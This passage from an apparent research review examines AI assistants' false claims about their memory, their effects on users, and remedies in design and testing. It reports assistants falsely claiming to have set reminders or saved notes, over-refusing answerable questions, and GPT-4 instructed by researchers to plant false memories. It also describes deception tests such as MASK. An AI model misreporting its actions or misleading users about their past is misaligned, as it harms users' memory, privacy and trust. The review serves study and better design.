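Every memory system made every model more likely to accept a false memory. Sycophancy doesn't obviously explain this increase, because the user was equally insistent with and without a memory system. Hu and colleagues also found that models gave the retrieved notes more than twice as much attention, relative to length, as the user's question. A false memory that closely resembles a true one may look confirmed when the true one is in the context. The low scores without a memory system are better evidence of sycophancy, since there were no notes to mislead the model.

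A clearer test would keep the record the same and reverse the user's opinion. If the record is empty, the researcher could write "We chose Dijon last week, didn't we?" in one conversation and "We've never talked about Dijon, have we?" in another. A sycophantic model would agree with the user in both. A model that habitually claims to remember would do so in both, and one with a stock denial would give it in both.

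Establishing deception requires more evidence, because the model must have been able to give the true answer and have said something else for a purpose. MASK, one of the evaluations that Blandfort and Pawar used, separates lies from mistakes in two steps. It first uses a neutral question about a statement to establish what the model treats as true. It then adds instructions that pressure the model to assert the opposite, and counts a contradiction as a lie.

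A researcher could adapt this to a memory note. If the model correctly names the user's course when asked neutrally, but denies knowing it when the denial would help it reach a goal, deception becomes a serious explanation. The two contexts should be equally long and contain about as much other information, so that the researcher doesn't mistake a failure to notice the note for deception.

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models hide what they know about their own behavior, using a method from surveys on sensitive subjects. They gave a model a list of actions and asked only how many it would take, not which ones. By comparing the totals for lists with and without a harmful action, they could estimate whether the model would take that action without making it say so. If the models had known how they would behave and hidden it, this method should have produced better predictions, but across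 six small models and four evaluations, the correlation between predicted and actual behavior was 0.00.

That result favours ignorance over concealment, but it doesn't rule out concealment in every case, and Blandfort and Pawar say they could not fully separate the two. In one evaluation of misuse, models almost always responded with denials when asked about any named model, but gave more varied and informative answers about AI agents in general. They had relevant knowledge but did not apply it to the question about themselves. A model could deny its memory in the same way, even with the notes in its context, without intending to deceive.

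## What false claims about memory do to users

The effect of a false claim about memory depends on the type of error, what the user already believes about the product, and whether they notice it. Much of the evidence is indirect, because it comes from experiments on genuine memory or on chatbots that were wrong about something other than a shared past.

| Error | Possible effect on the user | Evidence |
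|---|---|---|
| Invented recollection | Trusts the assistant too much, or comes to remember the invented event | Indirect: experiments on genuine memory, on warm chatbots, and on false details about a video or an article |
| False denial | Discloses more than they otherwise would | Indirect: an experiment with a chatbot that said it would not remember |
| False promise | Leaves a task undone | Mostly reasoning |
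| False record | Gets unsuitable replies and has to correct them | Direct, but only from interviews |
| Any error the user discovers | Doubts correct recall as well | Indirect: experiments on other chatbot errors |

### What people think the assistant remembers

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, about ChatGPT's memory. ("RAG" is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up stored text and adds it to the context.) Some participants thought an assistant remembers only within a single chat. Others thought the company trained the model on their conversations, and one worried about this use of personal data. A third group, often people with technical experience, described software that summarises a conversation or extracts points from it, which is closer to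 how these products work.

Many participants said they didn't know how memory worked. One was unsure whether the feature existed, and another, an AI researcher, had never used it.

Users who believe that memory ends with the chat have little reason to question "I can't recall earlier conversations", even when the product keeps notes, while those who believe that the model absorbs every conversation may find an invented recollection plausible. Zhang and colleagues also found that users opened a new chat to "reset" an assistant that was stuck on a bad instruction, because they believed its memory was limited to a single chat. This works only if the product doesn't carry the instruction over in a note or summary.

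Eighteen interviews can't show how common each belief is. Participants also used other assistants, such as Kimi, so a belief that was wrong about ChatGPT may have been right about another product.

Users also often don't ask for the notes that a product keeps. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* examined 2,050 entries from ChatGPT's memory and found an explicit request, such as "remember" or "note that", for only 84 of them (4%). The search used a fixed set of words and would have missed requests phrased differently, but ChatGPT evidently saved most entries without being asked. Users who don't know what has been saved will find it hard to tell accurate recall from invention.

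### Whether a claim to remember wins trust

A direct test would compare people whose assistant invents a shared past with people whose assistant admits it has no record. In the closest experiments, some people used an assistant with a real memory and others used an assistant without one.

In *Not Forgotten* (2026), people rated a humanoid robot head as more trustworthy (d = 0.62) and warmer (d = 0.56) when it remembered them, where d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations. But only 27 of 43 participants preferred the version with memory overall, a majority that could be due to chance.

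A much larger experiment found little effect on closeness. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 992 people who talked with a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models. The first kept nothing between sessions, the second received a growing summary of the participant's earlier conversations, and the third received a profile based on a questionnaire the participant had filled in beforehand.

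Participants noticed the memory, rating the model with it as more personalised than the model without it (d = 0.67). The table compares the two groups on other outcomes.

| Outcome | Effect of memory (d) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the model | 0.03 | No detectable difference |
| Self-disclosure, as participants rated it | 0.00 | No detectable difference |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | 0.05 | No detectable difference |
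| Plausible suggestions accepted | 0.17 | Higher with memory (p = 0.027) |
| Personal details in participants' messages | 0.25 | Borderline (p = 0.052) |

The suggestions came from a separate task, in which the model proposed unusual uses for a household object. The last two results are exploratory and need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. Closeness rose from session to session in all three groups, as did ratings of the model's competence and usefulness, so repeated contact mattered more than memory.

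On the first day, the second model had instructions on how to personalise its replies but no earlier conversations to use. Participants were less inclined to take its advice than advice from the model without memory (d = −0.35). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resist a model that seems to know them too soon, though they also point out that the instructions differed. If the first explanation is right, an assistant that pretends to know a new user could lose that user's trust.

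Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial with 2,028 UK adults, described in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the activations of Llama-3.1-70B to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", a style that included humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. They also gave about half the participants a version with summaries of their earlier conversations.

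Memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the model. It made the model seem more like a friend and less like a tool by 3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 14 points for the relationship-seeking manner. That manner also made people sadder, by 6 points, when the week's conversations ended.

The trial's most relevant result for invented recollections is that participants whose model had no memory perceived the relationship-seeking versions as 13.2 points more personalised than the others. A warm manner can therefore make an assistant seem to know a user even when it has no record of that user. The result doesn't isolate the effect of claims about a shared past, because the versions also differed in humour, emotion and many other respects.

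In both large trials, real memory did little to increase closeness or liking, so an invented recollection probably wouldn't increase them much either. But an invented recollection could still increase practical trust. A user who believes that the assistant still has last week's budget may not check whether today's plan fits it. This is an inference, and the small rise in accepted suggestions supports it only weakly.

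### False memories of a robbery and an article

An invented recollection could also change what the user remembers. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery. Fifty of them took a memory test right away. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

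One group answered the questions in an online form, another in a chat with a scripted program, and a third in a chat with GPT-4, which also commented on the answers. The researchers told both chat groups that they were talking to an AI police chatbot. Each percentage in the table is the share of the five false details that participants later said they had seen.

| Group | Same day | One week later | Confidence, same day (0 to 3) |
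|---|---|---|---|
| No questions before the test | 10.8% | 20.4% | 0.48 |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% | 0.84 |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% | 0.81 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% | 1.02 |

On average, people who talked to GPT-4 remembered 1.82 false details, compared with 0.54 in the group that went straight to the test. That difference is large, at about d = 1.2 when calculated from the published means and standard deviations. The GPT-4 group differed by about d = 0.7 from the group that used the online form, which asked the same questions without any comments.

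After a week, the figure for GPT-4 had hardly changed, but the figure for the first group had nearly doubled, so the gap shrank from 25.6 to 16.4 percentage points. Chan and colleagues suggest that people had confused what they saw with what they later heard or imagined. The memory test may also have contributed, since it asked everyone about the false details, such as whether one of the robbers had a tattoo.

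The differences in confidence scores between groups partly reflect how many people in each group had false memories. Any false detail a participant accepted scored at least 1, so group averages of 0.48 or 0.84 must include zeros for people who accepted none. A week later, the GPT-4 group still scored higher than the first group, by 1.12 to 0.68. Confidence in true memories was about the same in all four groups.

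The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to mislead people. It confirmed answers that agreed with a false detail, often added more details, and said other answers were inconsistent with the evidence. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, GPT-4 replied that this did not match its records. The participant later reported seeing a tattoo.

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of false details about a text on its readers. Each of 180 people read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. One group did nothing further, two groups read a summary by GPT-4o, and two discussed the article with it. In each pair, the model was honest with one group and mixed in false statements with the other.

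Participants answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 15 questions and rated their confidence in each answer. The misleading chatbot produced significantly more false memories than the other conditions. The misleading summary also produced a smaller rise, which was not statistically significant, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. Hedrih gives no effect sizes but reports that people who talked to the misleading chatbot recalled the fewest true points and were less confident about them than people in the honest conditions.

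Both experiments tested people's memory of a video or text they had just seen, not of a shared past with the assistant. But they suggest how an assistant might give a user a false memory of such a past. A user who writes "I now prefer the second route" and reads in the reply that it went through Dijon resembles a witness who half accepts that the robbers had a car and then reads praise for noticing it. In each case the reply confirms a mistaken premise and adds to it.

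A user, however, took part in any real conversation with the assistant and can often open the old chat. An ordinary assistant also has no instructions to plant errors. Remembering an entire conversation that never happened is a larger error than adding a car to the memory of a robbery. But people do sometimes remember whole events that never happened. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of eight earlier studies, with 423 participants, in which 30.4% formed a false memory of an event that researchers had suggested to them.

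### Disclosure to a chatbot that says it will forget

When an assistant says "I have no memory of earlier conversations", a user may feel free to tell it things they would not want stored. If the product does keep notes, the false denial has kept them from making an informed choice about their privacy.

Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) tested a similar statement in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*. In two sessions a day apart, 127 people in the United States talked to a chatbot that was either a "friendly stranger" that said it wouldn't remember them or a "friendly companion" that said it would. One session covered loneliness and relationships, and the other covered hobbies and tastes.

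People asked about loneliness first felt more comfortable answering the stranger (5.9 on a seven-point scale) than the companion (5.2). People asked about hobbies first showed no significant difference in comfort when the loneliness questions followed, but they enjoyed that more personal conversation more with the companion.

Greater comfort did not clearly lead to greater disclosure. People wrote an average of 84 words to the stranger and 71 to the companion, a difference that could be due to chance, and they rated their own honesty about equally. But one participant who talked to the companion described keeping answers about personal relationships vague.

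The stranger's statement was also only partly true, because the researchers logged everyone's messages to fix technical problems and count words, though they did not read them. In that respect, the participants were in much the same position as users who hear a false denial. But the difference in comfort may not come from the claim about memory alone, because the stranger also promised not to judge, and the companion displayed the previous day's chat on the screen.

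Real memory might increase disclosure too. In the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, the number of personal details in people's messages rose faster with the model that remembered them, although they didn't rate their conversations as more intimate. People might therefore share more with an assistant that denies having a memory because it feels safe, and also with one that remembers because they can build on what they've already said.

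### Missed reminders and repeated corrections

In the WildChat conversation about a phone call, the assistant falsely claimed to have set a reminder. The log doesn't show whether the user missed the call. If they also wrote the appointment in a diary, the claim did them no harm. But if they relied on the assistant, the claim did more harm than a refusal, after which they would have used a calendar.

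Users may also rely on a note that an assistant falsely claims to have saved. A user who thinks the assistant has recorded a nut allergy may not mention it the next time they ask for a recipe. The harm appears in a later conversation, where nothing connects it to the original claim.

*PAIR* (2026) studied a conversational agent that responds to people's emotions. Twelve participants reported that it forgot things. Nine described corrections that did not persist, or eventually stopped correcting it. One had to list everything again even after a conversation earlier the same day. The study doesn't establish that the agent had promised to remember these things, so it is at best indirect evidence on false promises. It does show that users can stop correcting an agent when their corrections don't last, which leaves errors in the record.

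### After a user discovers an error

Suppose an assistant makes 20 claims about earlier conversations, 19 of them correct, and the user catches the false one. The user could ignore all such claims from then on and lose the correct ones, or carry on as before and perhaps accept the next false one. It is more sensible to check the claims that matter, but that takes the most work.

Experiments on other kinds of error suggest that people come to trust an unreliable assistant less but can still be persuaded by it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants received advice from a helpful, an unhelpful or a mixed assistant, and feedback on that advice. Over four rounds, the unhelpful assistant went from persuading participants 56% of the time to 35%. Participants rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the helpful one. Yet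 on a final trial it still persuaded them 61% of the time, significantly more often than chance.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when a chatbot gave a wrong answer, more trusting people were less likely to reach the correct one, with each additional unit of trust reducing their odds by about 30%. When the chatbot was right, more trusting people did better, and sceptical people sometimes rejected good answers. If the same holds for claims about memory, a user who trusts the assistant less after catching one invented recollection will avoid some errors but also dismiss some accurate reminders.

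An assistant can win back part of the trust it has lost by correcting itself. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a social chatbot repaired people's trust by correcting its own factual error, although some participants still trusted it less than they had originally. The correction worked better when people felt a social connection with the chatbot, but only if that same chatbot made the correction. This is encouraging for memory errors, but an assistant can correct an invented recollection only if it has something to check the recollection against.

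### Companions with lost or invented histories

Users of companion apps such as Replika value the product partly for its shared history. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) collected posts from Replika's community on Reddit and classed 866 as complaints about a lack of continuity. The word "reset" appeared 315 times. The paper reports that the community reacted with grief when an update in December 2020 wiped users' accumulated history. People who post on a forum may be more attached than most users, and these posts concern the loss of a real history.

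Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed 14 users of companions and virtual characters, eight of them about memory. One said of a companion that remembers unprompted, "It feels like he is a real person." Another praised a companion for asking whether a batch of jasmine she had made had dried yet, because the question followed up on an activity they had shared. A third wanted a companion to recall specific details when they revisited the past, rather than just say it remembered.

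A user's preference for detailed recollections could make invented ones worse. "Sure, let's continue" would disappoint a user with this preference, while a reply with a place, a gesture and a date would please them if the details were right. An assistant without the details has to admit it or make them up.

One participant did find that the software had made up a romantic backstory for a fictional character, and had to correct it: "That episode does not exist." But users want the software to make things up in role-play, and this disagreement was about the character's past. The case is therefore weak evidence of how people react when an assistant invents a conversation with them.

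Participants in the same interviews directly reported false or misapplied records. An assistant put one user's academic details into material about someone else. Another participant objected that a companion treated them as introverted in every situation, although they were sometimes outgoing, and said explicit corrections could help.

Users outside companion apps also value continuity. Participants interviewed by Zhang and colleagues liked not having to re-enter the background to a long assignment, and one imagined the closeness of talking to "someone who knows you". In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot, 40.7% of the people whose chatbot remembered data from a wearable device praised its memory or its use of their data. A participant without this feature wished the chatbot could look for patterns in past conversations.

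Many people also want limits on what an assistant recalls. A participant in *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025) did not want a chatbot to bring up bad feelings again after an evening of venting. Such a user would welcome the promise "I won't mention this again," and would be hurt more if the assistant broke it than if it forgot that they prefer window seats.

### Why users can't easily check

A user can check a claim about a past conversation by finding the old chat, if it is still saved and they know roughly what to search for. Temporary chats don't appear in the history, so the user can only compare the assistant's claim with their own memory. If that memory has faded, the assistant's confident version may be the most detailed one available.

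Claims about the software are harder to check. Old chats don't show whether the model received a given note, and asking the assistant "Are you sure you remember that?" only gets another answer from the same model, with the same weaknesses. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of companion and assistant systems, points out that users may not see the processes that correct, replace or remove a record. Some companion systems also store their own conclusions about the user and the relationship, which users can't find by searching their messages.

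A smooth reply gives users no reason to make the effort of checking it. In the WildChat logs, some people kept returning with requests that the assistant could only pretend to fulfil.

Showing users what an assistant remembers seems to help. *What should AI forget?* (2026) cites research in which people rated a chatbot more highly when it displayed its memory and less highly when it had a memory but hid it. The review also reports that people are often surprised by what an assistant has stored, and become uncomfortable when those memories seem inaccurate. Higher ratings don't show that users caught more errors, but users can at least dispute a record they can see.

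### The charge of gaslighting

Gaslighting means manipulating people into doubting their own memory or perception. The word comes from Patrick Hamilton's play *Gas Light* (1938), in which a husband does this to his wife. Users may understandably call it gaslighting when an assistant insists, "You told me you have an anxiety disorder", though they never said so, or when it denies making a promise that is still on the screen.

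The charge has two parts, an effect and an intent. Some indirect evidence supports the effect. People who talked to the misleading chatbot in *Slip Through the Chat* became less confident about things they had remembered correctly, which is the kind of self-doubt the word describes. But Chan and colleagues did not find this with their robbery video, and neither study involved memories of the assistant itself.

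The evidence does not establish intent, which would need the same kind of proof as deception. An assistant with no record of last week's conversation has no true account to conceal, and one that repeats a false note is passing on what it was given. Even when an assistant denies a note that is in its context, there are simpler explanations, such as inattention. Users can still be harmed, because a person can lose confidence in their own memory even if no one intended it.

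People can, however, intend for a model to mislead its users. In both false-memory experiments, the researchers instructed the model to mislead participants. Someone who gave a public chatbot similar instructions would be using it to gaslight its users.

If a user writes "You're gaslighting me" and the assistant apologises for having done so, the apology doesn't settle whether it did. The apology may only be another case of a model agreeing with the user.

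## Ways of making claims about memory accurate

Users can rarely check what an assistant claims about its memory, so preventing false claims is mostly up to the company that builds the product. The company can change what information the model receives, what the model must do before it answers, and which statements come from the software instead of the model. None of these changes prevents every error. For example, telling a model that its memory is on doesn't stop it from repeating a false note saved there.

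### Telling the model whether its memory is on

The easiest change is a notice in the context that describes the current state of the memory. Anthropic already gives Claude the current date this way, through the system prompt in its apps at the start of every conversation. Those prompts do not apply to products that outside developers build on Claude, so these developers would have to write their own notice.

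A notice that reads only "Memory is on" would be too vague because, according to Anthropic, Claude has separate switches for saved notes and for the search of past chats, and a user can also turn memory off for a single chat. Pausing memory keeps the existing notes but stops Claude from using them, so if Claude then said "I have no notes about you," it would be right about its context but wrong about what the product has stored. A more useful notice would read "Saved notes: on, none stored. Search of past chats: on, this project only. Saving: on." The software should generate this notice from the user's settings for every call, because instructions that people write by hand go out of date, as Claude's did in August 2025.

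The notice could also cover gaps in the current conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, explains that ChatGPT's software shortens conversations that grow too long, prioritizing the newest and most relevant parts. The user may not know which parts the model still has access to. If the notice included "messages 1 to 40 are missing", the model could tell the user so instead of guessing what those messages contained. Similarly, if the notice included a line about discarded reasoning, the model could mention the gap when a user asks "how did you work that out?"

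A status notice can prevent false denials when notes exist, invented recollections when none do, and promises to save when saving is off. It can't correct a false note or show that a save has failed. The evidence that it works is indirect. In one study of personal assistants, models distinguished settled matters from proposals much better when given the status of each. But the programming models that Barkan and colleagues tested used only part of the evidence about their own failures, so a model might likewise read the notice and still give its usual denial. It is also uncertain whether models would heed prompts like the one in *AUGUSTUS*, which tell a model that it has persistent memory.

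Ordering a model never to say it lacks memory is a poor substitute for giving it a notice about its memory. Suppose 1,000 users ask about an earlier conversation, and the memory store is empty for 200 of them. If the model always obeys, it makes no false denials to the other 800. But for the 200, the accurate reply is "I have no record of that", which the order forbids. The model can instead change the subject, ask a question that avoids the issue, or invent a recollection. The problem is that the order, like any fixed answer, stays the same whatever the store contains. A conditional instruction avoids this by telling the model to use the notes if there are any and to say so if there are none.

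### Searching before any claim about the past

The second remedy is a rule that the model must search old chats before it claims or denies that something happened. The rule is needed because the model can learn from a notice that it can search, but not what a search would find. Searching prevents false denials that result from not looking, and it gives the model real details to use when it might otherwise invent them. The rule doesn't help when a record is false, because a search will retrieve a false record as readily as a true one.

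Software can enforce the rule better than a prompt can. When a reply mentions earlier chats, a program can check whether the model searched first, and send the reply back to the model if it didn't. But the program has to recognise such replies, and it would miss some that are worded unusually, just as the search for denials in the developer's log of 88 calls could have missed some.

An empty result calls for careful wording, because it is weak evidence that a conversation never took place. Let p be the share of users who are right that an earlier conversation happened, and m the chance that the search misses a conversation that did. If the search never returns a false match, the probability that the conversation happened although the search found nothing is

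pm ÷ (pm + 1 − p)

If 90% of users who mention an earlier conversation are right that it happened, and the search misses 20% of real conversations, the probability that the conversation happened despite an empty search is 0.18 ÷ 0.28, or about 64%. An assistant that replied "we never discussed that" would therefore be wrong more often than not. A second empty search with different words would lower the probability to about 26% if its misses were independent of the first one's. Often they won't be independent, since a chat inside a project may be inaccessible to both searches.

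When a search finds nothing, the model should report where it looked, ask for a detail such as the topic or date, and search again if the user supplies one. It should not carry on as though it had found the conversation. The software also has to return different results for "no match", "the search failed" and "searching is switched off". If all three return an empty list, the model can't report which one occurred.

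### Visible searches and inserted notes

A product's design determines whether users can see that a search took place. In 2025, Willison preferred Claude's visible searches to ChatGPT's inserted history because he wanted to predict how earlier material would affect the model.

The contrast between the companies was already fading when Willison wrote. The day before, Anthropic had announced summaries for its Team and Enterprise customers, which he thought looked much more like OpenAI's system, though he was glad that users could view and edit them. OpenAI later made its own retrieval more visible. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal* reported in January 2026 that Plus and Pro subscribers could now see past chats listed as sources when ChatGPT used them to answer a question. According to UD's *The Hidden Memory Problem in Every ChatGPT Conversation* (2026),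 OpenAI extended memory sources to all consumer plans on 5 May 2026.

The table compares the designs as Anthropic and OpenAI document them in late 2026.

| | Claude's chat search | Claude's saved notes | ChatGPT's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| How old material reaches the model | The model calls a search tool | The model reads notes during the conversation | The software looks for relevant context when it is likely to help |
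| What the user sees in the chat | The search itself, and citations that link to the original chats | A notice when Claude saves something on a sensitive topic | "Sources", which may appear below a reply |
| What the user can inspect | The original chats | All the notes, in a list of topics | The listed sources, and a summary that may omit details |
| Main gap | The model has to decide to search | Deleting a chat leaves its notes in place | Sources may not show every factor behind a reply |

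When searches are visible in the chat, a user who is told "I found nothing" can check whether the assistant searched at all. ChatGPT's list of sources is designed to show memories that affected the reply. If a model ignores a note and denies having it, as in the August 2026 case, the list might not include the note. To expose such a denial, a product would have to show users everything the software put into the context, including material the model didn't use.

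### Notes that lead back to their source

A note should record who said something, when, and in which conversation, so that users can spot false records. If "User has anxiety disorder" linked to the message "I've been stressed at work lately", a user could see that the software had inferred too much. According to its 2024 announcement, OpenAI's first memory feature did not link memories to specific conversations.

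A label alone may not make the model more careful, since naming the source made little difference in Kwon's experiment with Alice's access rights. The label is more useful to people, and to programs that compare the note with the original message.

Keeping the facts behind a conclusion has a larger measured effect. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon tested a one-line instruction to keep the source and drop any conclusion that a reader could work out from it. For the shopping problem with the wrong $55 total, the note would contain "7 notebooks at $4, 9 pens at $2". Models that read such notes recovered the right answer after a correction in 49% to 88% of cases when a weak model wrote the notes, and in up to 100% when a frontier model wrote them. Notes that kept only the conclusion did not produce this improvement, even when padded with neutral text to at least the same length, so extra length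 does not explain it.

Kwon found a similar effect on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks that scores an agent by the final state of a database. After a correction, models of every size took the right action in at most 14% of cases when the notes had lost the source, compared with 60% to 100% when the notes kept it.

The method works where the source is short and easy to identify, such as a list of prices. The benefit disappears when the source is too long to fit in the note or is mixed with too many irrelevant details, and the model has no indication of this unless the note records whether it is complete. Kwon also tried checking, when each note was written, whether the answer could still be worked out from it. Models recovered the right answer from 93% of the notes that passed and from none of those that failed. Few personal memories can be recalculated like a bill, so the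 results apply more to decisions and figures than to facts such as where a user's sister lives.

A link to an old chat shows that the chat exists but not that it supports the claim, so the link should open at the exact message. If the user deletes the chat but not the note based on it, the note should keep its date and speaker and indicate that the original is gone, so that neither the model nor the user assumes they can still check the note against it.

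### Confirmations that come from the software

False promises to save or delete a memory need a different remedy, because the model often can't observe whether the change was made. The software should reread the memory store after a save or deletion and confirm the change only if it took effect. The model can then refer to that confirmation instead of making its own promise.

Some current products show users when memory is saving information or is turned off. Anthropic describes a one-time notice that appears when Claude first declines to save something because it concerns a sensitive topic. If the user then allows such topics, another notice appears each time Claude saves something about one. Older versions of the mobile app can't display this second notice, so in those versions Claude doesn't save the information. In general, a product shouldn't save information if it can't show the user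 that it has done so. On the web and in the desktop app, a crossed-out icon next to a chat's title shows that the user has turned off memory for that chat.

When an assistant confirms that it has saved a memory, it should quote the stored text. "Memory updated" shows only that the store changed, and the new entry may be false. If a user says that her sister lives in Paris and the notice reads "Saved: User lives in Paris", she can correct the error immediately.

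Deletion is harder to confirm because the same fact may be stored in several places. OpenAI warns that deletions and memory updates can take time to spread through its systems, so an immediate "Deleted" could be premature. The message "Removed from saved notes; two chats still mention it" would be accurate if the software had searched the chats. But a search can miss some mentions, as Ohrimenko's example of running beside the Seine shows.

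Even with accurate notices, the model may write "I'll remember that" when no notice appears. A program can check the tool records for a successful save and, if there is none, remove the sentence or add "Not saved". This is simpler than judging whether a recollection is true, because the records show whether a save succeeded.

### Training and prompting for abstention

The remaining remedy is to make the model more willing to say that it doesn't know. The training experiments in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* reduced wrong answers, but they did not involve memories of users. The drawbacks are clearer, since the safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tried lowered accuracy as well as errors, and the memory system Graphiti refused 38% of the answerable LoCoMo questions along with most of the unanswerable ones.

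Whether more abstention is worthwhile depends on how often the record contains an answer. Let a be the share of questions with an answer in the record. Suppose training lowers the rate of invented answers on the other questions by r, and raises the rate of false denials on the answerable ones by d. The total number of errors falls only if

(1 − a) × r > a × d

If 90% of questions have an answer, r has to be more than nine times d for training to reduce total errors. For example, training might cut invented answers from 60% to 20% of the questions without an answer, but raise false denials from 5% to 15% of the questions with one. Per 100 questions, that prevents 4 invented answers and adds 9 false denials. The training could still be worthwhile if an invented answer did more than 2.25 times as much harm as a false denial, which is plausible for a question about a drug allergy and less so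 for one about a film recommendation.

Making a model generally reluctant to answer is therefore a crude remedy. Developers could instead train it on pairs of conversations that are identical except for the record. They would reward the model for answering when the record contains the answer and for abstaining when it doesn't. A model can't do well on both conversations in a pair by becoming more or less cautious overall.

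The product also has to let the model abstain. Kwon gave models on τ-bench a faulty memory and a set of tools. When one of the tools let them hand the case to a person, frontier models took the wrong action in at most 7% of cases, while open models and GPT-4o-mini took it in 78% to 96%. Without that tool, Claude Opus 4.8 was the only one of the four frontier models that refused to take the wrong action. A developer whose form has a required "agreed date" field should therefore add a "no record" option, which takes almost no work. But adding the option may not be enough for weaker models, since those in the test usually took the wrong action even when they could hand the case to a person.

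### What developers ask of their models

Both companies have published norms that cover claims about memory, at least in general terms. OpenAI asks its models to be forthright about their "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions", especially where something might surprise the user. This goes further than its rule against lying, which concerns intentionally untrue statements. A model that writes "I've saved that" by mistake has not lied, but it has misreported its actions. OpenAI also requires a model to be explicit when it can't carry out an instruction, which would apply to "remember this" when memory is off.

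OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update on 18 August 2026 that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. Both changes are relevant to memory, since a request like "let's go on from yesterday" often relies on the unsupported premise that the assistant can remember the earlier conversation.

According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, and should make clear any way in which it is failing to do a task. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger thezvi quotes a passage on honesty that says people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them "both about themselves and about the world".

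OpenAI and Anthropic differ in what they let businesses that build on their models change. OpenAI lets developers override its honesty default by explicit instruction. In its example, a company tells an assistant to hide that it runs on GPT-4, and the assistant may reply that it isn't sure. By the same reasoning, a developer could perhaps tell an assistant to be vague about its notes, though OpenAI warns that misleading people with a model's output may break its usage policies. Anthropic forbids Claude to deceive users in ways that could cause real harm or that they would object to, even if a business tells it to. Many users would presumably object if Claude falsely denied having stored notes about them.

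These documents set goals. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the specification as a target, not a claim that the models already meet it. In OpenAI's own evaluation, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s out of 100 for compliance. This overall score covers many kinds of behaviour, so it doesn't show how accurately the models describe their memory.

### "What did we decide last Tuesday?"

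On Friday 4 December 2026, a user opens a new chat and asks, "What did we decide last Tuesday?" The question gives no topic and presupposes both a conversation and a decision. In a design that combines the measures above, the context includes the date and a notice of what the assistant can search.

A keyword search would have few useful words to match. Willison's 2025 list of Claude's tools included one that retrieves recent chats and accepts "before" and "after" times. The model uses a tool like this to look for chats from 1 December. It finds one, in which the user compared two trains to Lyon and wrote, "Let's take the 9:04." The assistant replies, "On Tuesday 1 December you chose the 9:04 train to Lyon", with a link to that message. If the user had compared the trains without choosing one, the chat would confirm only part of what the user presupposed, and the accurate answer would be "We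 compared two trains, but I can't find a decision."

In the second case, the tool returns no chats from 1 December. Some people use "last Tuesday" for the Tuesday of the previous week, so the model also tries 24 November and again finds nothing. The assistant then replies, "I found no chats from 1 December or 24 November outside your projects. What was it about?" An empty list for a whole day is stronger evidence that there was no chat than a failed keyword search, because it doesn't depend on guessing the right words. But the list doesn't cover deleted chats, chats in projects or private chats that a product never saves. If the user answers "the train", the model can search all dates for that topic.

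In the third case, the user has turned memory off for this chat. In Claude, this also prevents the model from searching past chats, and the user can't change the setting after the first message. The notice includes this setting, so the model doesn't search. The accurate reply is "Memory is off in this chat, so I can't look at earlier ones. You can ask me in a new chat with memory on, or tell me what you decided." The assistant should not add that no decision was made, because it has no information either way. If the user answers "the 9:04, and please remember it this time", the software shows "Not saved: memory is off". The model can still use the train time until the end of the chat.

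### A test that counts the two errors separately

Developers could test whether these measures work by asking the same questions under different memory conditions. Existing scores don't come from such comparisons. In the recall test that OpenAI described in June 2026, each prompt requires a fact about the user, and the model earns credit for using it correctly. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports scores of 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. The remaining 17.2% in 2026 could be denials, wrong details or generic replies.

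The proposed test has four conditions, shown here for the question "What did we decide about the boiler?"

| Memory status | Accurate reply | Error to count |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Explains that it can't see earlier chats | False claim |
| On, with no record of the boiler | Reports that it found nothing, and where it looked | False claim |
| On, with the decision in the context | States the decision and its source | False denial |
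| On, with the decision only in an old chat | Searches, then states the decision and its source | False denial |

Each condition uses three wordings. "What did we decide about the boiler?" presupposes a decision, "Have we talked about the boiler?" is neutral, and "I don't think I've told you about the boiler" invites a denial. The two main results are

False claim rate = replies that claim a memory ÷ conversations with no accessible record

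False denial rate = replies that deny having a record ÷ conversations with an accessible record

An assistant that always denies having a memory is right 0% of the time when it has one and 100% of the time when it doesn't, and an assistant that always claims to remember gets the reverse. Averaging the two scores would give both assistants 50%, so the test should report each score separately and break it down by the wording of the prompt. If false denials are common only after "I don't think I've told you", for instance, the model is probably following the user's suggestion.

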